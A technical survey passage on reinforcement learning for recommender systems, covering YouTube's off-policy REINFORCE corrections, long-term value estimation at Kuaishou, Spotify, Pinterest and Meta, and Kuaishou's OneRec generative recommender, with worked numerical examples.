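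Weighting the logged data cannot correct for items that never appear in it. *Practical Counterfactual Policy Learning for Top-K Recommendations* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2022) states formally that the estimate is unbiased only if the old policy gives some probability to every item the new one might pick. Even if the old policy meets this condition, a log from a catalogue of millions of videos can still contain no example of most videos for most kinds of user.

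### What the one-step weight leaves out

In the ten-item world nothing follows a pick. In a real session, Ana's return also depends on the recommendations that came later, and the old policies chose those as well. The exact weight for a pick at step *t* has three factors:

- how often the new policy would bring users to this state, divided by how often the old one did
- π / β for the pick itself
- π / β for every later pick in the session, all multiplied together

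The third factor is unusable in practice because it varies so much that a few sessions would dominate training. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of the next ten picks, the product is 1,024, and if it is half as likely, the product is about 0.001. YouTube kept only π / β for the pick itself, a simplification called the *first-order approximation*.

This leaves an error that more data can't remove. For example, a bread-making lesson might lead to 20 more minutes of viewing if the next recommendation is the follow-up lesson and 2 minutes otherwise. The old recommender offers the follow-up 10% of the time, so in the log the first lesson leads to an average of 3.8 more minutes. Under a new policy that offered the follow-up 90% of the time, the average would be 18.2. The one-step weight still uses 3.8, so training will favor a video that is reliably followed by 5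 minutes of viewing over the bread-making lesson.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the loss from this shortcut is bounded by an amount that grows with the difference between the two policies. This is somewhat reassuring, but the bound is tightest when the new policy is close to the old one, which is when there is least to correct.

### Estimating what the old recommenders would have done

Computing the weight requires β(*a* | *s*), which YouTube didn't have. The team could not log it for recommenders outside its control, and some recommenders had no probabilities to record because they always showed their top-scoring videos.

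So Chen and colleagues trained a second softmax on the same user state to predict which video the mixture of old recommenders would pick. A mixture can be treated as random even if each recommender in it follows fixed rules. If one recommender always shows Ana cooking and another always shows her football, and each handles half of her visits, the log looks the same as one from a single policy that flips a coin between the two.

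The two softmaxes are trained on different log entries. The main policy uses only videos with a nonzero return, since a return of zero contributes nothing to the gradient. The estimate of β has to use every recommended video, clicked or not, or it would reflect what people liked as well as what the old systems showed. The team also kept the training of the β estimate from changing the shared user state, so that learning to imitate old recommenders wouldn't affect how the policy represents users. Training a separate network for β took more computation and didn't improve the results.

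Estimates of β contain errors, and dividing by β magnifies them for rare videos. If the old systems picked a video once in 1,000 times but the model's estimate is once in 10,000, every click on that video gets ten times the weight it should. Liu and colleagues note that estimating these probabilities accurately is not easy.

### Capping the weights

Even with a perfect β, rare picks make training noisy. Suppose the new policy gives a video a 10% chance, the old one gave it 0.1%, and the video earns a reward of 1. Its weight is 100, and it will appear about once in 1,000 log entries. Its true contribution to the new policy's expected reward is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, but an estimate from 1,000 entries has a standard error just as large.

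YouTube limited each weight to a maximum, *c*:

*w* = min(π / β, *c*), with *c* = e³ ≈ 20

The video's expected contribution and its standard error both fall from 0.1 to 0.02. This helps the rest of the catalogue, because the gradient adds up contributions from many videos, and a handful of rare ones with huge weights can drown out those with plenty of data. It doesn't improve the estimate for this video, since signal and noise shrink together. It also introduces bias, because the policy now underrates the video by a factor of five, even though the correction was meant to help videos that the old recommenders rarely showed.

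Liu and colleagues explain that without such limits, training can give nearly all of the probability to a single item. This can happen for a rare kind of user when the log contains only a few items and one with a low β happened to earn a reward. They also prove a bound on the error of a weighted estimate that is proportional to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of log entries. By that bound, raising the largest weight from e³ (about 20) to e⁵ (about 148) would require about 55 times as many entries to keep the same guarantee.

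Chen and colleagues also tried rescaling the weights within each batch and penalising differences between the new policy and the old one. Neither further improved live results. Another remedy is to subtract a constant, called a *baseline*, from every return. With uncapped weights this adds no bias, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum, Σₐ π ∇log π, is zero. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the constant that makes the gradient least noisy, and in simulated recommendation it substantially sped up training. At YouTube a baseline would have required more computation, because unclicked videos would no longer contribute zero and so could not be skipped.

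### From one video to a set of sixteen

The method so far finds the best single video, but a candidate generator has to supply many. Choosing whole sets directly is infeasible because 20 million videos can fill Ana's six thumbnails with about 6 × 10⁴³ different ordered slates.

Chen and colleagues simplified the problem by imagining that the system draws *K* times from π and removes duplicates. A video with probability *p* fails to appear in all *K* draws with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so its chance of getting into the set is

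α = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

They then replaced π with α in the policy gradient. By the chain rule, ∇α = (dα/d*p*) ∇*p*, so the update is the earlier one times an extra factor:

λ = dα/d*p* = *K*(1 − *p*)ᴷ⁻¹

For *K* = 16, the setting YouTube used, the multiplier behaves like this:

| Probability *p* on each draw | Chance of being in the set | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 13.8 |
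| 0.1 | 81.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 0.0005 |

When the policy rarely picks a promising video, the update that raises the video's probability is almost 16 times as large as before. Once a video is nearly certain to be shown, the updates stop raising its probability, and other videos can take up the rest. With *K* = 1, the multiplier is always 1, so the correction is the same as the ordinary one.

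A second simulation isolates the effect. One item is worth 10, another is worth 9, and the other eight are worth 1 each. All ten appear equally often in the log. With the ordinary correction, the policy puts almost all of its probability on the best item and gives the second-best barely more than the rest. With *K* = 2, it keeps substantial probability on both, about 0.6 and 0.4 by Rawat's reading of the published chart. Maximising the formula exactly gives 0.53 and 0.47. If duplicates are counted once, two draws from the first policy nearly always total 10, because both are the best item, while two draws from the exact solution average 14.3.

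The derivation assumes that the user interacts with at most one item in the set and that an item's expected return doesn't depend on the others. Both assumptions can easily fail on Ana's grid. She may watch the cooking clip, then go back and tap the dog video. If two of the six thumbnails show nearly the same lasagne recipe, the second is worth little once she has watched the first, but the multiplier is calculated as if the two were unrelated. The videos also compete for her attention, and the one at the top left has an advantage because of its position, regardless of its content.

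In YouTube's pipeline, the ranker chooses among nominations from all the candidate generators, so a nominee's return also depends on what the other generators nominate and where the ranker places that nominee. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) address the evaluation side of this problem in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*. They estimate how a new candidate generator would perform, including the effect of the changed set of options it creates. Accounting for this change made their estimates less biased on synthetic and benchmark data than those from methods that ignore it.

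Liu and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Chinese delivery and shopping company Meituan, instead treat the slate as a sequence in which each choice depends on the items already placed. The weight for the whole slate is then a product of *K* ratios, so small differences between the new and old policies can produce a very large weight. With 16 places and a ratio of 2 at each, the weight is 65,536. To avoid this, they weight each place by its own ratio alone and add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one, because dropping the other ratios does little harm while the two policies are similar. The drawback is that the new policy moves away from the old recommendations more slowly.

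### Sampling from the softmax

Importance weighting requires logs that include some unusual recommendations. Picking videos at random would supply them, but Chen and colleagues ruled this out for YouTube because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. Instead, the policy samples videos from its own softmax distribution, a method called *Boltzmann exploration*. A nearest-neighbour search first finds the *M* highest-scoring videos, where *M* is much larger than *K*. The system always nominates the few most probable of these and samples the other nominees from the rest in proportion to their probabilities.

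A higher temperature *T* spreads the probability more evenly across the videos. For three videos with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%, and at *T* = 2 they are 51%, 31% and 19%.

This is a cautious form of exploration. Two videos with the same score have the same chance of selection, even if one has a million views and the other has none. An upper-confidence rule like LinUCB would favour the one with no views. A good video that the model wrongly places outside the top *M* can't be selected.

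### The live tests

YouTube tested each change separately against the production system at the time. Most versions became the baseline for the next test, so the gains don't add up to a total.

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploration data | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-*K* correction, *K* = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |
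| Raising the cap from e³ to e⁵ | −0.52% | Not reported |

To test exploration, the team first changed only how the policy served recommendations. Drawing videos at random with *T* = 1 made no significant difference to viewing time, which showed that the randomness did little harm but not whether the data it produced was useful. To test the data, they split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two groups got a policy that always nominated its top videos, trained on those two groups' data. The last group got the sampling policy, trained on its own data and that of the 90%. Both models therefore had the same amount of data, and only 5% of users had supplied any exploration. The sampling policy increased viewing time by 0.07%, which is encouraging given how little exploration data it had. Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain after a full launch but give no later figure.

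The test of the off-policy correction compared a model that weighted examples by return alone with one that also used the importance weight. With the correction, the share of nominations from outside the control model's most-nominated videos nearly tripled, as the ten-item simulation would lead one to expect. Both models learned from the full log, almost all of which came from users of the control version. The new policy therefore had little chance to learn how people reacted to the less familiar videos it nominated, so a short test may have understated its value.

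The top-*K* test used the corrected policy as its control. A later test supports the result. Setting *K* back to 1 reduced viewing time by 0.66%, and setting it to 2 reduced it by 0.35%, while *K* = 32 did about as well as 16. A follow-up with *K* = 8 gained another 0.15%, so 16 was a good setting but not the best.

In the capping test, Chen and colleagues raised the cap but did not remove it, although they describe this as "lifting" it. They attribute the resulting 0.52% drop to the policy overfitting to a few logged picks that happened to earn high rewards. The drop is large compared with the other figures, and it came from changing one constant. The tradeoff between bias and noise mattered about as much to viewers as the choice of algorithm.

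### Whether users enjoyed it more

Chen and colleagues take the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment", but the figures don't support this. If people watched more videos in about the same total time, they spent roughly 0.5% less on each. They may have found more videos they liked or abandoned more of them early. In 2012 YouTube had counted the opposite change, fewer clicks and more watching, as an improvement. In the top-*K* test, people watched for longer and viewed slightly fewer videos, and Chen and colleagues count that as an improvement too. The number of videos viewed can't be the evidence of success if both a rise and a fall are compatible with it.

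The claim about long-term satisfaction is even weaker. The reward stops after 10 hours at most, and the tests ran for days. The published results include no survey answers or counts of users who came back.

It is unclear whether counting hours of future reward contributed to the gains. Each test compared two versions that had the same reward and horizon but differed in something else. Importance weights, caps and the top-*K* multiplier would all be needed in a bandit problem too, and both simulations are bandit problems. Testing the sequential part would require comparing this policy with one trained on immediate reward alone, and Rawat notes that the paper contains no such comparison.

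### Adding a critic

Google later tried to remove the error left by the one-step weight. *Off-Policy Actor Critic for Recommender Systems*, published at the ACM RecSys conference in 2022, reports in its abstract that the approximation produces policies that fall short on the long-term outcome they are supposed to optimise. Minmin Chen, who was first author on the 2019 paper, and her co-authors added a second model, called the *critic*, to the policy, which is called the *actor* in this setup.

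The critic estimates what each video would be worth if the new policy made all the later picks. In the bread-making example, it would learn that the follow-up lesson leads to 20 minutes and that the new policy offers it 90% of the time, so it would value the first lesson at 18.2 later minutes instead of the 3.8 in the log. The critic adjusts each estimate toward the next reward plus its own estimate for the next state, instead of using the return that the old recommenders produced. Such estimates can introduce errors of their own, which is one reason the 2019 team preferred policy gradients to *Q-learning*, a method that relies entirely on these estimates.

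The version with a critic did better than its baseline in offline and live tests, according to the abstract, which gives no figures. The abstract also reports that the original REINFORCE policy had significantly improved on a sophisticated supervised system, a comparison the 2019 tests did not include.

Unexpectedly, the recommendation policies were too pessimistic about videos missing from the log. Reinforcement learning from logs is usually too optimistic, because a model can assign high values to actions that never failed in the log. The softmax probably contributes to the pessimism, because its probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of a logged video lowers the probabilities of all the untried ones.

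### What exploration is worth over months

The gain of 0.07% made exploration look barely worthwhile. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary A/B tests measure its value poorly. Showing videos that users may not like immediately lowers engagement somewhat, while the benefits, better data and more known good videos, also reach the control group. The Google team ran experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users to separate the loss from the benefits.

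In the first, they gave each arm 5% of users and 5% of the videos, and users saw only their own arm's videos. One arm reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. A video lost this help once it had collected a set number of positive interactions, and the team counted how many videos then did well without it. Compared with the other arm, 119% more passed 100 positive interactions within a week, and 58% more passed 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more passed each of the higher thresholds, up to 10 million. Exploration had therefore found videos that could succeed on their own. The gap between the arms kept growing, which the team traced to creators in the exploration arm making more videos that went on to find an audience.

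Su and colleagues tested whether a larger stock of discoverable videos makes users better off by hiding a random share of the catalogue from each user in one group for four weeks. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell. The loss was larger when more videos were hidden, and it grew with time. The researchers infer that enlarging the stock would raise satisfaction, but they rightly call this a hypothesis, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, and the benefit of adding more videos could level off.

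In a third experiment, which avoids that step, one model trained only on data from a 5% group whose system explored, and another only on data from a 5% group whose system didn't. Both then served users through the same system with no exploration, so only the training data differed. The model trained on exploration data led to higher user satisfaction, and its lead kept growing over three months. This is better evidence than the 2019 test because the two groups in that test also got different serving rules. The growing lead also suggests that a test lasting days would have measured only the start of the effect.

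The team's exploration method, *Thompson sampling*, also improved on sampling from a softmax. It estimates each candidate's score and how uncertain that score is, draws a random value from that range, and ranks the candidates by their draws. The cooking clip has a 6% tap rate after 10,000 showings, with a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. The baking clip has a 4% tap rate after 100 showings, with a standard error of about 1.96 points. The baking clip would therefore get the higher value about 16% of the time, and less often as evidence against it built up. The uncertainty comes from the same kind of matrix formula as LinUCB's, applied to the 128 numbers in the ranking network's last layer. It was higher for newer and less popular videos, as it should be, and barely depended on how active the user was.

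In a six-week test on 0.3% of traffic, this method raised positive interactions with new videos by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. Unlike the viewing time in the 2019 tests, this last measure is meant to reflect what people thought of the videos. But a user counts as satisfied if a model predicts a good survey answer, so the measure's accuracy depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

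## Estimating the long-term value of a recommendation

The *long-term value* of a recommendation is the expected return after showing it, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). YouTube's REINFORCE policy took its returns directly from the log. Other systems train a model to predict long-term value, or a proxy for it, and rank items by the prediction. A recommendation's long-term value always depends on what the recommender does next. For example, the bread-making lesson was worth far more when the follow-up came after it.

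### Sessions, return visits and months

The session is the shortest of the three usual horizons. The video policy that Ben Ayed and colleagues built at Pinterest counts rewards until the user leaves, with a discount factor of 0.75, so a save ten videos later counts for less than 6% of its full value. A longer horizon includes whether and how soon Ana opens the app again. Some systems predict outcomes months ahead, such as how many of the next 60 days she will listen to a podcast.

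Each extension makes learning harder because the outcome takes longer to observe. A session usually ends within the hour, a return visit may take days, and a 60-day count takes two months, which is too late to help recommend a podcast while it is new. Outside events also have more influence. Ana may open the app tomorrow because it is Saturday or because a friend sent her a link. More recommendations could also have contributed to the outcome. At the average rate in VK's logs, a user sees more than 1,300 videos in 60 days.

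Suppose one clip has a tap rate of 6% and another 8%. About 1,300 random showings of each are enough for the gap to reach two standard errors. If the clips instead differ in how likely their viewers are to come back the next day, at 60% and 60.1%, the same standard requires about 1.9 million showings of each, which is more than most videos ever get.

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) compares estimating a recommendation's long-term value to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. There were two further problems with the paper's podcast recommender at Spotify. If a listener follows a show for two months, the credit could go to the recommendation that introduced it, to later ones that reminded her of it, or to the playlist that came before. Separate teams also run Spotify's home page, search and playlists, and each works towards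 its own immediate results.

### Temporal-difference learning

A recommender could wait for the session to end and then average the returns. *Temporal-difference learning* starts sooner. After each step, it moves the estimate for one item towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next item:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and the next item, and the learning rate α is the share of the gap between the old estimate and the target that each update closes. Say the app estimates that the cooking clip is worth 6 minutes. Ana watches it for 2 minutes, and the app then shows her a bread video with an estimated value of 7. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3. That is 2.3 above the old estimate, so the new estimate is 6 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 6.23. If Ana had left after the clip, the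 target would have been 2 and the estimate would have dropped to 5.6.

This version, called *SARSA*, uses the item that the current policy showed next, so it estimates long-term value under that policy. *Q-learning* instead uses the highest estimate among all the items the app could have shown next. If that estimate were 9, the target would be 10.1 and the new estimate 6.41. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of showing the item with the highest value at each later step, even when it learns from the log of a policy that chose badly. However, the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, and each update carries this error into the estimate for the previous item. Ben Ayed and colleagues limit the error with *double Q-learning*, in which one network picks the next item and another estimates its value.

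### SlateQ

Ana sees six thumbnails at once, and estimating a separate value for every possible set of six is hopeless. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoid this with a method called SlateQ. They estimate what each item is worth if the user picks it, and then combine the items:

*Q*(*s*, *A*) = Σ P(*i* | *s*, *A*) × *Q̄*(*s*, *i*)

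Here *A* is the slate, P(*i* | *s*, *A*) is the chance that the user picks item *i* from it, and *Q̄*(*s*, *i*) is the item's long-term value if the user picks it. The sum includes a term for a "none of these" option.

The formula assumes that the user picks at most one item from each slate, and that both the reward and her next state depend only on that item. The first assumption holds well enough on YouTube, which logs a return to the page as a new event. The second can fail, as Ie and colleagues acknowledge, because a thumbnail that Ana ignores may still make her curious about its subject.

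The method also needs a model of how people choose. A common one gives each option an appeal *v*, including the option "none of these", and sets its chance of selection to *v* divided by the total appeal of all the options. Suppose the slate has room for two of these three videos, and "none of these" has an appeal of 1 and leads to no viewing.

| Video | Appeal *v* | Long-term value if picked |
|---|---|---|
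| Clickbait | 3 | 4 minutes |
| Bread lesson | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Dog clip | 1 | 5 minutes |

When the slate holds the clickbait and the bread lesson, Ana picks the clickbait with probability 3/5 and the lesson with probability 1/5, so the slate is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 minutes. If the dog clip replaces the clickbait, she picks the clip, the lesson, or nothing with probability 1/3 each, and the slate is worth (5 + 12) / 3 ≈ 5.7 minutes. The second slate gets fewer taps, 67% instead of 80%, but it is worth more because the clickbait was taking taps from the lesson.

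Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best slate exactly. A quicker rule multiplies each item's appeal by its value and picks the items with the highest products. In the example, the products are 12, 12 and 5, so this rule picks the worse slate. The rule isn't guaranteed to find a good slate, but it did well in Ie and colleagues' simulations, and they used it on YouTube.

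In that live test, a small share of users had a home page for three weeks that was ranked using predicted long-term engagement instead of predicted immediate engagement. The team kept the network design, the input features and the other predictions in the score, so the comparison isolates the effect of the longer horizon better than most. They trained the model with SARSA on consecutive visits to the home page and discounted later engagement by the time between visits, so viewing on a later day could count too. Sessions under the new ranker had more engagement time, and the difference was statistically significant. Ie and colleagues chart the gain over the course of the test but don't report an overall figure or whether people came back more often.

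### Retention as the reward

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that Kuaishou trained to bring users back to its app sooner. Training minimizes the discounted sum of the times between a user's last request in one session and first request in the next. At each request, the policy sets eight weights, one for each of eight predictions such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums of these predictions.

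The policy discounts by 0.95 from one session to the next and not at all within a session. If it also discounted by 0.95 at every request, a return time 50 requests away would count for only 8% of its value, so it would barely affect the early choices in the session.

Return times are noisy, so the reward divides each return time by a predicted one. Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so Kuaishou uses a separate policy for them to keep them from dominating training for everyone else. The delay before return times are known is harder to fix. In the meantime, the policy also learns from watch time and interactions, so retention is only part of what it is trained to improve.

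In a live test against an automated search for good ranking weights, the policy had raised app opens by 0.450%, daily users by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seventh-day retention by 0.063% after about 100 days. Cai and colleagues consider a 0.01% change in retention statistically significant at Kuaishou's size. But the two systems differed in method as well as goal, so the test doesn't show how much the retention reward contributed. The team tested the effect of the horizon separately only in simulation, where counting later gaps as well as the next one cut the average gap from 2.00 to 1.96 days.

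### Early signals of long-term use

Spotify's recommender scores a podcast that the listener hasn't tried yet by multiplying two predictions:

score = P(she tries the show | she sees it) × E[days she listens in the next 60 | she tries it]

If 10% of listeners try a comedy show and then listen on 3 days, it scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. A history show that 6% try and then play on 8 days scores 0.48 and ranks higher. In one A/B test that Maystre and colleagues report, ranking shows this way raised listening from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected. A new show has no 60-day record, however, so the system had to give all new shows the same default number of listening days.

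*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by using each day of listening data as it arrives. The model learns from older shows how listening in the first days relates to listening over all 60. For a new show, it starts from that pattern and updates its estimate daily, so someone who found the show ten days ago contributes ten days of evidence. In simulations with Spotify data, this did almost as well as a hypothetical system that could see all 60 days immediately. Judging shows only by whether listeners came back on the second day did much worse, even with more data. Without the pattern from older shows, the new method was no better than waiting for the full 60 days.

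Spotify then ran a two-month test on a shelf of podcast suggestions, with the method that waits 60 days as the control. The new method increased days of listening per impression by 7% across all shows and by more than 50% for recent releases. People tried slightly fewer shows overall, a tradeoff the scoring formula allows. The figures count only listening that began on the shelf, so some of the increase may have replaced other listening in the app.

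Pinterest has used a simpler early signal, which is whether people return to items they save. The system described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* links each save to later visits to the saved item and favours items that people are likely to revisit. It raised the number of active users by 0.1%.

### Learned downstream rewards

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic search for early signals. The team studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks, and looked for behaviour that predicted at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users became that active. Saving images and following one image to related ones both predicted the increase. Clicks and light browsing across many topics seemed to predict it too, but both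 were associated with a lower chance of an increase once the team adjusted for how much each person had seen.

The team turned these findings into three rewards for the ranking model, which still trains by supervised learning. The table shows the live results on the home feed. A "successful" session contains at least one action such as a save, search or download, and "core" users are the more active ones.

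| Reward | What it counts | Successful sessions (core / other users) | Time spent (core / other users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Later saves, downloads and screenshots in the session | +0.24% / +0.48% | +0.09% / +0.10% |
| Penalty for quick exits | Images that someone opens and leaves almost at once | +0.16% / +0.16% | +0.46% / +0.24% |
| New interests | Engagement with items unlike the user's established interests | +0.10% / +0.10% | +0.16% / +0.11% |

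The first reward also raised weekly active users by 0.1%. For the penalty, the team initially penalized every exit within one second. Average results on the home feed improved, but engagement and retention fell among less active users. Lowering the limit to half a second for that group reversed the decline. The team would have missed the problem if it had looked only at the average over all users or run a shorter test.

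A signal that predicts return visits well may not cause them. Pinterest users with longer sessions came back about two hours sooner, but keen users have longer sessions and come back sooner anyway, so lengthening a user's session won't necessarily bring that user back earlier.

In *DCEO*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to build this distinction into training for product search on the shopping site Taobao. One model combines predictions of outcomes such as clicks and purchases into a score for each product. A second model predicts a shopper's long-term value, such as her total spending over the following days, from information about her and the average score of the products she saw. The first model is trained to combine its predictions so that a given percentage rise in the score produces the largest predicted rise in long-term value. In a 41-day test, this increased sales value by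 0.36% compared with a conventional score. But the second model still learns from ordinary logs, so differences between shoppers that the logs don't record can distort its predictions.

### A survey question that predicts return

Meta looked for the same kind of signal in surveys. Bakhshi and colleagues asked some viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They asked others whether the video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests. A model given only each person's behaviour and background correctly predicted whether they would return the next day 78.0% of the time.

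| Survey answer added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this | 83.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% |

Meta then trained a model to predict the answer to the "return" question for everyone else. The ranker moves a video up if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76% and down if it is below 38%. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, so the gain in retention was barely distinguishable from zero. Complaints showed a much clearer drop, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%.

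At the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several other platforms said that at least one of their survey models tracked long-term retention and that other models didn't, depending on the survey's wording and how they defined retention.

### Simulated users

Many teams train their policies on simulated users, which are models fitted to logs. Cai and colleagues used one model to predict a user's reactions to a video, another to predict when the user leaves, and a third to predict the day the user returns. A computer can simulate months of visits quickly, and it can put the same simulated user through two different policies, which no live test can do. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained their policy by running 1,000 simulation processes in parallel for two days.

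Simulated results may not carry over to people. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy for Kuaishou based on the value of the whole future relationship between a viewer and an author, from first click to follows and paid gifts. This table compares simulated and live gains for three systems.

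| System | Measure | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ayed and colleagues | Views of at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Ben Ayed and colleagues | Saves | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Cai and colleagues | Next-day retention | +5.3% | +0.053% |
| Li and colleagues | Watch time | +535% | +0.131% |

Every simulation correctly predicted the direction of the live effect. At Pinterest the predicted sizes were roughly right too, but for the two Kuaishou teams the simulated gains were about 100 and 4,000 times larger than the live ones. The simulators explain only part of that gap. Both teams built theirs from a public dataset, and the live policies had to improve on a production system that was already well tuned.

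Small errors in a simulator also grow over a session. If real users stay for another video 85% of the time, they watch 6.7 videos on average. A simulator that sets the chance at 90% predicts an average of 10, which is 50% too high. Training then adds to the error because it favors the videos the simulator scores highest, including those that score highly only by mistake. The logs can't correct these mistakes in situations they don't cover. For example, if no earlier policy ever showed anyone fifteen bread videos in a row, there is no data on how tired of bread people would get.

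One partial safeguard is to test a policy on simulated users who don't behave as its designers assumed. Ie and colleagues trained SlateQ with one model of how users choose, then tested it on users who read each slate from top to bottom. It still produced 4.3% more engagement than random recommendations, compared with 2.3% for a ranker that ignored future engagement. Q-learning beat SARSA in their main simulations, as expected. In this test, when both used the same quick rule for building slates, Q-learning did slightly worse because it had relied on the wrong model during training as well.

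### Whether a longer horizon serves users better

If clickbait that Ana regrets makes her less likely to open the app next week, an estimate of its value includes that loss only when the horizon extends to next week. Several results from live platforms fit this argument. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time at first and increased it later. When Pinterest penalised images that people left at once, time spent rose while hides and reports fell. Maystre and colleagues also found that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with.

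But people also come back out of habit, so return visits are weak evidence of benefit. Maystre and colleagues say their system works by encouraging listening habits, and a day of listening earns the same reward whether the listener looked forward to the show or put it on from routine. Habit isn't a harm in itself, since many people want a daily routine with a podcast.

In the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user keeps coming back as long as a session is worth more to her than her next-best option. Retention then shows that the app is better than that option, but not by how much.

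Meta's survey offers weak support for the objection. Answers to the "worth your time" question didn't help predict who came back, as they should have if people returned because their earlier visits had been worthwhile. However, the model already had 28 days of each person's behaviour, which may have contained the same information. Habit probably also matters more for tomorrow's visit than for next year's, and Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish longer-run value to users.

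A policy with a long horizon can also increase the platform's income. On Kuaishou's international app, Kwai, the viewer-author policy of Li and colleagues raised live-stream revenue by 38.64%, with a wide margin of error. Revenue would rise whether viewers found performers they were happy to support or bought gifts they later regretted. A policy trained to maximize reward over months could even increase that reward by changing what people want.

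Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) gives more weight to what people deliberately choose. It calls users' own controls and settings the most robust evidence of long-term value, where they exist. Because only a fraction of people use them, it also suggests looking at the accounts someone follows. Both show endorsement more directly than a return visit does, though a follow from three years ago may no longer reflect what the person values.

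In a direct test, researchers would give two groups rankers that differ only in how far ahead they optimize, then ask everyone some months later whether they were glad they had spent the time. The live tests at Kuaishou, Spotify, Pinterest and Meta measured visits, listening, sessions and complaints instead.

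## Generative recommenders trained with reinforcement learning

In most of the systems described so far, reinforcement learning controlled one stage of a pipeline or a few weights in a formula. Since 2025, some large apps have replaced all or part of the cascade of retrieval and ranking with a *generative recommender*, a transformer that produces recommendations much as a language model produces words. Reinforcement learning can then train the whole model. Kuaishou has published the most detail about such a system, in *OneRec Technical Report* and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*.

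Cost was one reason for switching to OneRec. More than half of the old pipeline's serving resources went to storing and moving data, and training the ranking model used only 4.6% of the processors' computing capacity. OneRec uses 23.7% and costs about a tenth as much to run.

### Semantic IDs

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. Kuaishou has billions of videos and keeps adding more, too many for each to have its own token, so OneRec gives every video a *semantic ID*, a sequence of three tokens. In one version, each token is a number from 1 to 8,192.

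The tokens come from repeated clustering. A separate model turns a video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five of its frames into an embedding. The model is also trained to give similar embeddings to videos that appeal to the same people. The standard method *k-means* then sorts the embeddings into 8,192 clusters, and the number of a video's cluster is its first token. Subtracting the cluster's centre from the embedding leaves a *residual*, the part that the first token doesn't capture. Clustering all the videos' residuals gives the second token, and repeating the subtraction and clustering gives the third.

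Suppose the embedding of the cooking clip has just two numbers, 7.3 and 2.6:

| Level | To encode | Nearest centre | Token | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7.3, 2.6) | (6.0, 3.0) | 412 | (1.3, −0.4) |
| 2 | (1.3, −0.4) | (1.0, −0.5) | 87 | (0.3, 0.1) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 1905 | (0.1, 0.0) |

The clip's ID is 412-87-1905. The three centres add up to (7.2, 2.6), which is close to the original embedding. Another cooking clip would probably also start with 412, so the model can apply what it has learned about similar videos to one uploaded a minute ago.

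To recommend a video, the transformer reads Ana's history and generates the tokens in order:

P(video | Ana) = P(*s*₁ | Ana) × P(*s*₂ | Ana, *s*₁) × P(*s*₃ | Ana, *s*₁, *s*₂)

If the three probabilities for the cooking clip are 20%, 30% and 10%, its overall probability is 0.6%. The model makes three choices, each among 8,192 tokens, instead of one choice among billions of videos. *Beam search* keeps the most probable partial IDs after each token and extends only those. OneRec's production version ends with 512 candidates.

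### Why imitation has a ceiling

The model first learns to predict the IDs of videos in the log, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the log's frequencies. Suppose that, of the videos the old cascade showed to people like Ana, 60% were about cooking, 38% about football and 2% about pottery. A model that matched the log perfectly would generate pottery videos 2% of the time, even if those people watched every pottery video to the end. *OneRec Technical Report* describes this as the ceiling of traditional recommendation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, add that a video may have a high probability because of habit or popularity, even though the user would have liked a less likely one more.

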